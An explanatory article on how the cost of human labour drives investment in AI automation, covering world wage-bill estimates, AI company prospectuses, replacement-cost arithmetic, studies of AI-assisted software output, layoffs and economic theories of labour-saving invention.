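# Economic motives for automating human work and their role in sustaining AI progress

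## The argument and the size of the wage bill

Firms have bought machines to save on labour since the first textile mills. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends this to work done mainly with words, numbers and judgement, such as drafting a contract, answering a complaint or writing software. A few AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general models and sell access to them. Much of what they hope to sell is a substitute for work that people are now paid to do. Since wages are the largest cost in most economies, the possible sales look enormous. A common view is that this prospect will keep money flowing into research, and keep AI improving, for as long as there are salaries left to save.

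The view rests on a chain of five claims:

1. Labour is costly. A little over half of the world's income goes to people for their work.
2. Replacing it pays. A firm that gets a machine to do the same work for less keeps some of the difference, and whoever sells the machine keeps some too.
3. The prospect of that payment attracts money, often years before the savings exist.
4. Money buys capability. Developers spend it on researchers, data and compute (the computing power that trains and runs models), and better models come out.
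5. Capability widens what machines can replace, which brings more of the cost of labour within reach and starts the cycle again.

Each of these claims could fail while the others hold. A clerk in a low-wage country may cost less than the software. A developer may save its customers billions and then lose its own margin in a price war. Investors can lose patience, and a model that costs ten times as much to train can turn out hardly better than the last one. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all of them together about a one-in-three chance. This calculation is crude, because a claim that is only partly true may slow the cycle without stopping it, but it shows why the high cost of labour does little to establish the whole argument.

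Besides wages, scientific curiosity, military rivalry and national prestige motivate spending on AI research. Developers also want to use AI to build better AI. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz analyzes Anthropic's share prospectus and identifies this as the company's core business plan, under the name "closing the loop". He reports that the company believes it will lose to its rivals without it. This motive also involves wages, since such a system would take over work done by some very well-paid researchers.

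### What would have to persist

People who call AI progress persistent may mean that the desire to automate persists, that the funding does, or that the progress itself does. The desire is the easiest to establish, because employers almost always prefer to pay less for the same work. Funding lasts only if investors and customers keep paying, and investors can stop even while employers still want cheaper labour. Progress depends on technical facts that demand cannot change. For decades, passengers would have paid a lot for a four-hour flight from London to Sydney, yet airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1970s. Even good evidence that firms want to automate is therefore only weak evidence that models will keep improving. The argument also needs evidence that funding will continue and that it will produce technical progress.

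A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, and a job is a set of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, chases late payers and explains the accounts to the owner. Automation means that a machine does a task that a paid person did before, as when software enters the invoices. Augmentation means that a machine makes a person more productive at work the person still does, as when the bookkeeper still enters the invoices but software catches the errors and doubles the pace.

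The distinction between augmenting and automating work matters a great deal to the bookkeeper, but either can leave a firm with the same payroll. If a firm has a fixed number of invoices and its bookkeepers become twice as fast, it needs half as many of them. A firm that automates the invoices may keep everyone on and have them chase more debts. Forecasts often group these outcomes together. Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said in October 2026 that AI would over time affect around 40% of jobs worldwide, "either augmented or downgraded or eliminated", according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). An augmented job and an eliminated one have very different effects on a household, and possibly on an employer's costs.

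### Early statements

The argument predates the companies that now profit from it. In "How Long Before Superintelligence?", an essay of the late 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was confident that people would choose to build machines far cleverer than themselves once they could. He reasoned that every step along the way carries large economic payoffs, and that the computer industry will keep investing as long as it faces competition and can make a profit. He listed relief from boring or dangerous jobs as one of several benefits, alongside better medicines and entertainment, and added a military motive. His economic case was therefore about commerce in general, and the narrower argument that the main reward is the money now spent on wages became prominent later.

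OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence, the company's stated goal, as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI could have used a test of reasoning or conversation instead. The Charter is poor evidence of a profit motive, since OpenAI was still a non-profit at the time. But a developer that measures success by paid work has a reason to aim its research at paid work, whatever its legal form. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to need substantial resources for its mission, an early and modest version of the claim that money buys capability.

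### What the world pays for work

The wage bill is everything paid to workers in a firm, a country or the world in a year. The usual way to estimate the world's wage bill is to multiply world output by the labour share of income, which is estimated by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work and employment. The ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2024) describes the labour share as the proportion of a country's total income that employed people earn by working.

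For output, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2026 gives $118.2 trillion in 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026, both at market exchange rates. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) has $118.4 trillion for 2025, so the two institutions agree closely. On the labour share, Dawn's *Labour income falls amid rising inequality* (2024) reports the ILO's estimate as 52.3% in 2022, with no change in 2023 or 2024. A contributor's column, Entrepreneur's *Software Ate the World. AI Will Eat the Winners*, credits the ILO with 52.4% and applies it to 2026. A tenth of a percentage point comes to a little over $0.1 trillion, which is nothing at this scale. The sums are:

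- 2025: $118.2 trillion × 52.3% = about $62 trillion
- 2026: $126.3 trillion × 52.4% = about $66 trillion

Either figure overstates what employers could save. The ILO counts as employed anyone who works for pay or profit, including hundreds of millions of smallholders, street traders and other self-employed people. Their earnings are labour income, but no employer would gain by replacing them. The size of the wage bill also depends on the exchange rate. At purchasing power parity, which values a haircut in Dhaka at roughly what it would cost in the United States, the IMF's figure for world output in 2025 is $210 trillion, and the same labour share gives a wage bill of $110 trillion. That is the better measure of how much work people do, but the $62 trillion figure is more relevant to a company that has to pay for its chips in dollars and whose customers compare its price with a local salary.

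Total pay has grown over two decades of automation even as labour's share of income has fallen, which suggests that the wage bill is not a fixed sum that automation can only shrink. The ILO finds that the labour share fell by 1.6 percentage points between 2004 and 2024, with nearly 40% of the fall in the pandemic years 2020 to 2022. *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (UN News, 2024) reports that output per hour rose by 58% over the same period and labour income by 53%. The ILO puts the resulting shortfall in workers' income at $2.4 trillion a year in purchasing-power terms, and warns that generative AI (models that produce text, images and code) could lower the labour share further. But smartphones, cloud software and many industrial robots came into use during these years, and people still earned money from other work in place of whatever the machines took over.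 This is somewhat encouraging for sellers of automation, because new wages have so far replaced those that automation removed.

For now, AI models compete mostly for cognitive work, and splitting the wage bill between cognitive and manual work takes some guesswork. The ILO's *World Economic and Social Outlook* (2025) offers a starting point. It finds that nearly one worker in four is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. The exposure is medium for 16.3% of workers and high for another 7.5%, meaning that the technology could automate most of the latter group's tasks. If these workers earned the world's average pay, the whole group would receive about $15 trillion of the 2025 wage bill, and the highly exposed part less than $5 trillion.

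They surely earn more than that, because office work is concentrated in rich countries and, according to the ILO, high exposure falls particularly on high-skill occupations, which tend to pay well. At twice the average, the exposed quarter would receive about $29 trillion. Georgieva's figure of 40% of jobs gives $25 trillion at average pay and $37 trillion at one and a half times the average. Exposure is also an imperfect measure of cognitive work, since teachers and surgeons think for a living but have to do much of their work in person. A fair guess is that the world pays somewhere between $20 trillion and $40 trillion a year for cognitive work. The midpoint is $30 trillion, but the range is too wide to quote any single number with confidence.

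### Two prospectuses

In 2026 two companies published figures of this size. Each was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange, and had to file a prospectus describing its business. Companies preparing an IPO often quote an addressable market, the revenue they would have if they won all the demand they say they could serve.

Anthropic's filing puts the economic value of the work that knowledge workers did in 2025 at more than $40 trillion, according to *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Anthropic did not call this an addressable market, though reporters read it as one. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, the estimate is global and exceeds the roughly $30 trillion that the Journal had earlier led readers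 to expect.

SpaceX, the rocket maker that bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, claimed a potential market of $28.5 trillion. The figure covers AI, satellite connections and space, with AI the largest, and most of it comes from projections of how the AI market will grow, so it can't serve as an estimate of wages. The Korea Herald, citing the filing, reported that reaching it would take technology nobody has yet built, including solar-powered data centres in orbit. The figure also shouldn't be added to Anthropic's $40 trillion, because both include demand for AI.

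Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market' is worth…*, recalls that Uber claimed a total addressable market of $6 trillion in 2019 by valuing all the miles that people travel in private cars and on public transport, and that some analysts dismissed the figure as marketing. Uber was counting journeys it might one day sell, whereas Anthropic counted the value of work that people do, including work that no one has ever thought of buying from a software company.

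In the filing, Anthropic describes AI as augmenting knowledge workers. It says AI has the potential to make them "meaningfully more productive", and that the company's near-term opportunity is to expand the value of their work. Investors have been blunter. Sebastian Duesterhoeft, a partner at Lightspeed Venture Partners, told the Financial Times that AI "captures labour spend" where older software competed for technology budgets, and that at some point it takes over human workflows from end to end. The Decoder's *Investors believe AI will replace labor costs instead of just software* presents this reasoning as the basis for a funding round that valued Anthropic at $350 billion. Alex Brunicki of the venture capital firm Backed VC told Nolan that for a product that does the work from start to finish, the addressable market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

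A company selling shares to the public while hostility to AI is growing has reasons to prefer the gentler wording, though it is only a guess that they shaped the sentence. The phrase "near-term" leaves the longer term open. Both descriptions may also fit the same sale. A law firm that buys a model to speed up its associates has bought augmentation, and if it then hires half as many associates, it has also cut its spending on labour. Anthropic and Lightspeed differ in how they describe what customers will do with the extra productivity, which neither company controls.

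### Does $40 trillion fit?

The answer depends on what "economic value" means. *El negocio que Anthropic promete a sus inversores vale 40 billones* (a Spanish *billón* is an English trillion), a Spanish commentary published by Xataka, takes it to mean roughly the total pay of knowledge workers. On that reading, knowledge workers receive about 65% of the world's wage bill. If they are the quarter of workers whom the ILO counts as exposed, they must earn 2.7 times the average wage, or nearly six times as much as everybody else. If they are 40% of workers, 1.6 times the average is enough. This reading is possible, but it is at the very top of the range above and requires a broad definition of knowledge worker.

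On the other reading, economic value means output, which includes firms' profit and rent as well as wages. Forty trillion dollars is about a third of world output in 2025. At the world's average labour share, about $21 trillion of that would be pay, near the bottom of the range. This reading seems more natural and makes the $40 trillion figure easier to believe, but it also makes the figure less useful to an investor who wants to know how much firms could save on salaries.

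Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called the earlier figure of $30 trillion absurd because the whole output of the United States is $32.5 trillion a year, but the $30 trillion figure covers the whole world. The size of the number is defensible, but the value of work is a poor guide to how much revenue a company can earn by automating it. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* points out that a market figure of this sort measures the total money available, and that Anthropic does not claim it will collect that money. If AI displaces a dollar of wages, the employer saves it first, and competition may force it to pass most of that saving on to customers, as the column in Entrepreneur concedes. Anthropic's own filing cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that spending on AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion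 by 2031. Spread over even five years, that is $4.5 trillion a year, about a ninth of the headline figure, though the company added that it thought the impact could be greater.

Anthropic still found buyers at $83 a share, above the range it had set, and began trading on 19 November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. When the sale closed a day later, Anthropic (2026) put the total at 1.127 billion shares, or about $94 billion before fees. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) describes the sale as the largest public offering on record. The previous record was SpaceX's, at about $75 billion in June. One cannot tell from the sale how many of the buyers had wages in mind. Brunicki expected professional investors to treat the giant market as a mission statement and build their own forecasts from contracts and products, and thought small investors were more likely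 to take it at face value.

Neither group needed to believe the $40 trillion figure. An investor can doubt nearly all of it and still have a reason to buy, because even one per cent is $400 billion a year, twice the annual sales that Anthropic reportedly hopes to reach by the end of the decade.

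## When an employer gains by replacing a person's work

Whatever Anthropic earns from its $40 trillion will come from employers who decide, one task at a time, that a machine is worth paying for. Suppose a person who earns a wage of w an hour needs h hours for a task, so that the employer pays wh for it. An AI model attempts the same task at a cost of a. Somebody has to check the result, which costs c, and in a fraction q of cases the check finds a failure and a person does the whole task again. On average the employer now pays a + c + qwh, and gains by switching when

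a + c < (1 − q)wh

The left-hand side is what the employer spends on every attempt, and the right-hand side is the pay it saves on the attempts that succeed.

In an illustrative case, an analyst earns $50 an hour and takes two hours to write a market summary, so the summary costs the employer $100.

- A routine summary: $8 for the AI, 20 minutes of checking ($17) and a 20% failure rate ($20) come to about $45.
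- A difficult one: $8 for the AI, an hour of checking ($50) and a 70% failure rate ($70) come to $128.

The AI costs $8 in both cases. Even if it were free, the difficult summary would still cost $120, so a price cut does little for work that the model usually gets wrong and that takes a long time to check. A model's score on a benchmark built from paid work gives an employer some idea of q, but hardly any of c.

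The condition also assumes that the checker catches every failure. Suppose one summary in a hundred goes out with a mistake that costs the firm $5,000. That adds $50 to the average cost per summary and cancels nearly all of the $55 saving on the routine summary. An employer can tolerate more errors in marketing copy than in tax returns, even if a model is equally good at both.

To gain, an employer also has to turn the hours saved into money. In the routine case, people spend 44 minutes on each summary, including checks and redone work, down from two hours. A firm with 30 analysts who do nothing else could manage with 11. A firm with one salaried analyst gains only if it cuts her hours or finds her other work worth paying for. Estimates of time saved therefore tend to overstate what employers gain, at least until they next have to decide whether to fill a vacancy.

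The employer also has to pay once to reorganise the work, which means connecting the model to the firm's records, rewriting procedures and training the people who will check its summaries. If this costs $200,000, the firm needs about 3,600 routine summaries to earn it back. A firm that produces 10,000 a year recovers the cost in four or five months, while one that produces 500 needs seven years, by which time the software will be out of date. Even the larger firm may do better to wait if it expects better models next year and would have to reorganise again to use them.

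### How wages feed back into the choice

Because the condition depends on the wage, the same tool can save an employer money in one country and lose it in another. With an $8 tool, 20 minutes of checking and one failure in five, replacement saves money only where people earn more than about $6.30 an hour. At $5 an hour, the job costs $10 when a person does it and nearly $12 when the machine does. If the tool cost $2, the threshold would fall to about $1.60 an hour.

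*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) models this kind of choice across a whole economy. In the model, inventions reduce the labour needed for production but require more capital. Only countries with high productivity, where wages are also high, adopt them. Adoption makes those countries even more productive, which widens the gap between rich and poor countries. If AI follows this pattern, it will affect the wage bills of rich countries well before the rest of the $62 trillion, even for work it could do equally well in every country.

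Zeira's producers face a given list of inventions. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), both automation and the creation of new tasks for people respond to profit. Automation makes it cheaper to produce things with labour, which discourages further automation and encourages firms to create new tasks for people. If displaced analysts compete for the remaining jobs and the wage falls from $50 to $40, the saving on each of the analyst's routine summaries drops from about $55 to $43. Automating the summaries still saves money, but a task that was only just worth automating at $50 no longer is.

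How much the brake matters is an empirical question. In a summary for general readers, Acemoglu and Restrepo describe a powerful force towards balanced growth but concede that it may not be powerful enough. The brake also works slowly, through the labour market, while the price of a given level of AI performance can fall sharply within a year. If the wage falls by a fifth and the tool's price by three-quarters, the employer in the example still saves almost $49 a summary. A falling wage does more to discourage automation when the machine costs nearly as much as the people it replaces.

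### Jobs made of linked tasks

In most jobs, each task builds on the result of the one before, so a mistake in one can ruin the rest. Economists call this an O-ring structure, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, in the newsletter aleximas, traces the idea to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, in which the quality of the steps is multiplied together to give the quality of the whole. If a job has five steps and a worker gets each right 95% of the time, the whole job comes out right 77% of the time. A machine that does one step perfectly raises this to only 81%, because the worker can still make mistakes in the other four.

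Handing work between a person and a machine also costs money. Suppose the analyst's two hours consist of four half-hour steps, each costing $25, and that a machine can do any of them for $2 without failing. Each handoff, in either direction, takes somebody ten minutes ($8) of explaining or checking.

| What the machine does | AI cost | Handovers | Saving per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One middle step | $2 | 2 | about $6 |
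| Two adjoining steps | $4 | 2 | about $29 |
| All four steps | $8 | 2 | about $75 |

In the example, four times as much automation produces twelve times the saving. An employer who tests a model on one step might reasonably conclude that it isn't worth using, even though it would be worth using for the whole job. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) build a theory around unbroken runs of machine-executed steps, which they call chains. They find that the usual rule of giving each step to whoever is relatively better at it can fail. In the example, it could be worth letting the machine do a step badly if that avoids two handovers. They also find that steady improvements in AI quality can produce uneven gains in productivity.

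Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a similar conclusion by considering how workers spend their time. A person relieved of one task can concentrate on the others and do them better, so automating one task changes what the firm would gain by automating the next. Firms may have to automate several tasks at once, even when the technology improves smoothly. As long as some tasks still need a person, those tasks become more valuable, and the worker's income can rise. Gans and Goldfarb infer that indices which add up the exposed tasks in each job will overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other.

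The ILO's exposure figures may mislead in either direction. An occupation may seem safe for years because no model can do one of its steps, and then lose many jobs soon after a model can. Automating the last step can be worth far more to an AI seller than automating the first, so the seller has a reason to keep improving a product that customers already find quite good. Small savings today are therefore weak evidence of whether later savings will be small or large.

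### What firms have done so far

The longest-running US evidence on AI adoption comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys a large sample of firms every two weeks. The share that reported using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in autumn 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025. The bureau later broadened the question, so the higher figures since then aren't comparable with the earlier ones. A firm counts as a user whether it has one chatbot subscription or has rebuilt its back office around AI, and its answer doesn't show whether AI replaced anyone's work.

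Anthropic's Economic Index classifies samples of conversations with the company's model, Claude, by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the model. In the September 2025 edition, the task was handed over in 77% of business use through Anthropic's programming interface, against about half of conversations in its chat app. Anthropic calls handing over a task "automation", but the category would include a summary that nobody was ever paid to write. Still, the index suggests that firms that build AI into their own software mostly want it to finish the task.

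#### A company that tried to double its output

Software firms offer the best test of whether finished tasks turn into savings, because their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months and chose to measure it by merged pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that have been submitted for review and added to the main program. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound on what firms can expect.

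Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level by April 2026. Much else changed over those months, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. Two statistical methods designed for staggered adoption give a smaller average effect of roughly 14 to 18%, which is at best marginally significant, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The tools were not assigned at random, and keen developers may simply have used them more. The effect is fairly clearly positive, but its size is uncertain.

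The tools were cheap compared with a salary. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 for each developer who submitted code. If a developer costs the employer $12,000 a month, the employer recovers the $856 once the tool raises the value of that developer's work by about 7%. But spending per pull request rose more than tenfold over the same months, so each additional pull request cost much more than the first ones had.

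Checking proved harder to scale. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the company responded mainly by having software do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, and the typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before. In terms of the replacement condition, the company kept c down by having people check a smaller share of the work. That is a real saving only if the failures are still found. The share of changes that developers had to reverse did not rise, which is reassuring, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

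The company doesn't seem to have used the gain to employ fewer developers. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, which implies that about 50% more people were contributing code, including some managers who had written little before. This was large-scale augmentation, and the company used it to produce more software. The number of pull requests doesn't show whether customers wanted that much more software.

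#### From code to products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, with records of their use of AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software.

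Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the later human steps, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows it. An elasticity of zero would mean the two are needed in fixed proportions, and a high elasticity would mean either can readily replace the other. In a simplified version with an elasticity of 0.25 and two equally weighted inputs, doubling the AI's part while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an infinite amount of AI raises it by only 26%, so a team gains little from more code if it can't review it.

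The study also covers four large app marketplaces, where new apps became more common from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. The additional apps may have been poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The data also don't cover software that firms write for themselves, where an employer can save money without finding new customers. The matching is careful, but the study is observational, and people probably adopt coding tools when they have a lot of code to write.

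Together, the two studies support the second claim in the chain, that replacing work pays, but in a weaker form than the raw output figures suggest. AI takes over writing code at a price that looks low beside a programmer's pay, but demand and the work people still have to do limit the employer's gain. Generative AI has also gone furthest in software, so most other employers have probably gained less so far.

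### Layoffs and the reasons firms give

A few companies say they have already replaced large numbers of people with AI. In February 2026 Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Dorsey said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year (CNBC, cited in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, *The AI Layoff Trap*, 2026). The same paper reports that Salesforce, a business-software company, replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents.

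Klarna, a Swedish payments company, retreated further from its plans than either. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again but kept the assistant. Most likely, the assistant saved money on simple enquiries, but the company had underestimated how many of the others would go wrong, or what it would cost when they did.

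Companies' stated reasons for layoffs deserve a good deal of suspicion. By crediting AI, an executive can present the cuts as progress instead of admitting the mistake of hiring too many people. Salesforce sells AI agents for customer support, so its account of its own layoffs also advertises its product. Where the public is hostile to AI, however, a firm that has replaced its clerks with AI may prefer to call the layoffs restructuring.

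Block's case fits more than one explanation. The company may have been undoing years of rapid hiring, since it had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and remained larger after the cut than it had been before the pandemic. A sudden cut of that size also seems odd if AI takes over tasks gradually. But Gans and Goldfarb's model allows for a long period without change, after which a firm automates a whole bundle of tasks at once.

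A company's actions over the following year are better evidence than its announcement. If AI really took over the work, the company should keep serving as many customers without rehiring or sending the work to a contractor, and its bill for AI should rise. This is why Klarna's hiring was informative. Dorsey's statement about Block is good evidence that he thinks investors and staff will accept AI as a reason, but only modest evidence about what AI can do.

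### When competitors push each other too far

An employer who satisfies the replacement condition gains at the prices it faces. Whether employers gain as a group is less clear, because the people they lay off are also customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model this problem with several identical firms that sell the same kind of product and each choose what fraction of their tasks to automate. Each automated task displaces one worker. The first tasks are easy to automate, and each additional one costs more to integrate.

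With their example parameters and a wage of $100 per task, AI does the task for $30, so the firm saves $70 before the cost of integration. The displaced worker recovers $30 of the lost $100 through a new job or benefits and is $70 worse off. Workers spend half their income on the sector's products, so the sector loses $35 in sales. If there are seven firms of equal size, the one that automated bears only $5 of that loss, and its six rivals bear the other $30.

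Each firm therefore weighs a saving of $70 against a loss of $5, while a single owner of all seven would weigh it against a loss of $35. Let s be the saving, ℓ the sector's lost sales, N the number of firms and k how steeply integration costs rise. Each firm then automates a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, but the fraction that would maximise their combined profit is (s − ℓ)/k. With seven firms, the first fraction is nearly twice the second, and the ratio approaches two as the number of firms grows. A firm's formula doesn't depend on its rivals' choices, so each firm automates the same amount even if all of them foresee the outcome. If they all promised to automate less, the agreement would collapse because each firm would gain by breaking it.

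Even the single owner would automate a good deal here, since the $70 saving is more than the $35 in lost sales. The worst case arises when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. If AI costs $80 per task, the saving is $20 and the loss of sales is still $35. Leaving integration costs aside, the seven firms as a group would do best to automate nothing. Yet each firm gains $15 by automating a task, whatever the others do. When they all do so, each ends up $15 worse off per task than if none had.

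Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also test whether the market would correct excess automation. Falling wages, which limit automation in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, reduce the excess by shrinking both the saving and the lost sales, but they eliminate it only if pay falls so close to the cost of AI that firms no longer find it worthwhile to automate. More productive AI increases the excess because each firm automates more in the hope of taking sales from its rivals, and none succeeds because they all do the same. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task as the remedy.

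The result depends on strong assumptions. The model covers one sector and one period, and its workers spend half their income on the products of the sector that employs them, which is far too high a share for most real industries. When a bank dismisses a clerk, banks as a whole lose very little of her spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs in one sector reduce spending in all the others, so a single sector understates the problem. This is fair, but if the sector stands for the whole economy, the basic model's assumption that owners spend none of their profits in it is hard to defend. In an extension where owners do spend some of their profits in the sector, the excess disappears with the first set of numbers once they spend half, but with the second set it remains however much they spend.

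The outcome also depends heavily on what happens to the people who lose their jobs. If they soon find work that pays as well, the sector loses no sales and firms automate the right amount. If they find better-paid work, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think full recovery is unlikely because past studies found large and lasting earnings losses among displaced workers. If firms were automating too much, they would expect profits to fall in industries with large layoffs, but they acknowledge that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough for this to happen.

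## Whether costly labour leads to labour-saving inventions

An employer deciding whether to automate a task chooses among existing tools. For AI to keep improving, someone also has to find it worthwhile to invent better ones. Unlike the employer, an inventor pays for the invention once, before knowing whether it will work, and then earns a little from every firm that uses it. Economists have argued for almost a century about whether high wages encourage labour-saving inventions in particular.

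The British economist John Hicks claimed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that costly labour leads to labour-saving inventions. He thought a change in the relative prices of the factors of production (labour, land, machinery and other inputs) encourages invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". Historians took up the idea, and H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American industry mechanised faster than British industry in the 19th century because American workers were scarce and expensive.

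The economist W. E. G. Salter objected that a firm wants to cut its total costs and doesn't care which cost it cuts. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, of which $60 is labour and $40 is machinery. The firm's engineers can look for a way to save 10% of the labour, worth $6, or 20% of the machinery, worth $8, so they should choose the machinery. If wages rise by a fifth, labour costs $72 and the labour-saving idea is worth $7.20, which is still less than $8. Higher wages make the idea more attractive, as Hicks expected, but not enough to change the choice, because machinery is so much easier to save. The firm may also respond to higher wages by using less labour. If it cuts hours by a quarter, its labour bill falls to $54 and the labour-saving idea is worth only $5.40, less than the $6 it was worth before wages rose.

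### Price and market size

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, considers the inventor's profit instead of the firm's costs. When a factor becomes scarce, the goods it produces become expensive, so an invention that helps it produce more of them is worth more. This is the price effect. But there is also less of the factor to use the invention, which is the market-size effect. For labour L and capital K, the two combine as follows:

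profit from inventing for labour ÷ profit from inventing for capital = price effect × L/K

Inventing for labour here means making workers more productive, which may or may not save labour. The strength of the price effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. If existing technology stays the same, the price effect is proportional to (L/K)^(−1/σ), and the whole ratio of profits is proportional to (L/K)^((σ − 1)/σ). Suppose that emigration halves the number of workers relative to capital:

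| Elasticity σ | Market size | Price effect | Relative profit from inventing for labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 0.5 | × 4 | × 2 |
| 1 | × 0.5 | × 2 | unchanged |
| 2 | × 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |

Where machines are poor substitutes for people (σ = 0.5), inventors gain by working on tools for the remaining workers. Where machines are good substitutes (σ = 2), the smaller market for those tools matters more, so inventors work on improving capital instead. The new technology reduces the relative demand for labour in both cases. In the first, better tools mean that a firm needs fewer people to go with its machines, and in the second, better machines take over some of the work. Hicks was therefore roughly right about the direction of invention, though for more complicated reasons than he gave.

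### When scarcity leads to more invention

An economy could redirect its inventors without inventing more. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, finds that scarce labour encourages innovation overall if better technology lowers the marginal product of labour (the extra output from one more worker), and discourages it if better technology raises that marginal product.

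Suppose a town has 100 looms, each of which needs one weaver, and its weavers have no other work. An inventor offers a device that lets a weaver tend two looms. If the town has 100 weavers, the device adds no cloth, and the weavers would accept a pay cut rather than lose their jobs to it, so no mill will pay much for it. If the town has only 80 weavers, the device brings 20 idle looms back into use, so it is worth more when labour is scarce. It also lowers the marginal product of labour, because an 81st weaver would add a loom's worth of cloth without the device but none with it.

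If the inventor instead offers a faster loom that doubles each weaver's output, it adds 100 looms' worth of cloth with 100 weavers but only 80 with 80. This invention raises the marginal product of labour, and a shortage of weavers makes it less profitable.

The distinction is similar but not identical to the one between automation and augmentation. The two-loom device augments the weaver, but it lowers the value of an additional weaver because the number of looms is fixed, as is the number of invoices in the bookkeepers' case.

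In one of Acemoglu's worked examples, technology shifts tasks from labour to capital, and a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5. Inventors respond by raising the level of technology from 0.75 to 0.80, while employment falls by nearly half. In some versions of the model, output can still grow. But in many standard growth models, technology makes every worker more productive, as the faster loom does, and scarce labour always slows innovation. In models where machines take over tasks, scarce labour tends to encourage it. Acemoglu thinks the textile machinery of the 18th and 19th centuries may well have met his condition for scarce labour to encourage innovation, and that newer technology may not.

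He also doesn't count every change in technology as an advance. If every firm already uses the best method for its circumstances, an American mill that is short of workers may buy machines that would have reduced output in Britain, where workers were plentiful. The American mill has changed its technology without improving on the British one. Scarcity of workers can cause an advance only if there was too little invention beforehand, for instance because inventors collect just part of the benefit they create. That condition plausibly holds in most industries, including AI.

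### Farms that lost their workers

To test this, economists need cases in which labour became scarce for reasons unrelated to technology, and farming has supplied several good ones.

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Cotton planters there relied on poorly paid black workers, whom they kept partly by threats and partly by offering protection from other white people's violence. After the flood, the planters in effect ran many of the refugee camps, where guards beat black people and made them work. Many of these workers left for good. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) follows 163 counties in four states from 1900 to 1970 and compares flooded counties with others in the same state that were similar before 1927.

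By 1930, the black share of the population had fallen by 14% in flooded counties relative to the others. Farm equipment was worth about the same in both groups that year, but by 1940 it was worth between 46% and 81% more in the flooded counties, depending on which other differences between the counties Hornbeck and Naidu allow for. Counties near other large southern rivers, which did not flood in 1927, showed no such pattern. The delay makes it unlikely that farmers were just replacing equipment that the water had ruined.

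The total population of the flooded counties hardly changed, since white people moved in, but the planters had lost workers whom they could hold at low wages. Their labour costs presumably rose, though there are no county wage records to confirm this. The planters had resisted the change, and land values didn't jump, as they would have if mechanisation had been a missed opportunity. This is convincing evidence that more expensive labour leads farmers to use more machines, but it doesn't show whether it leads to invention, because, as Hornbeck and Naidu point out, the flood was probably too small to give anyone a reason to develop new machines.

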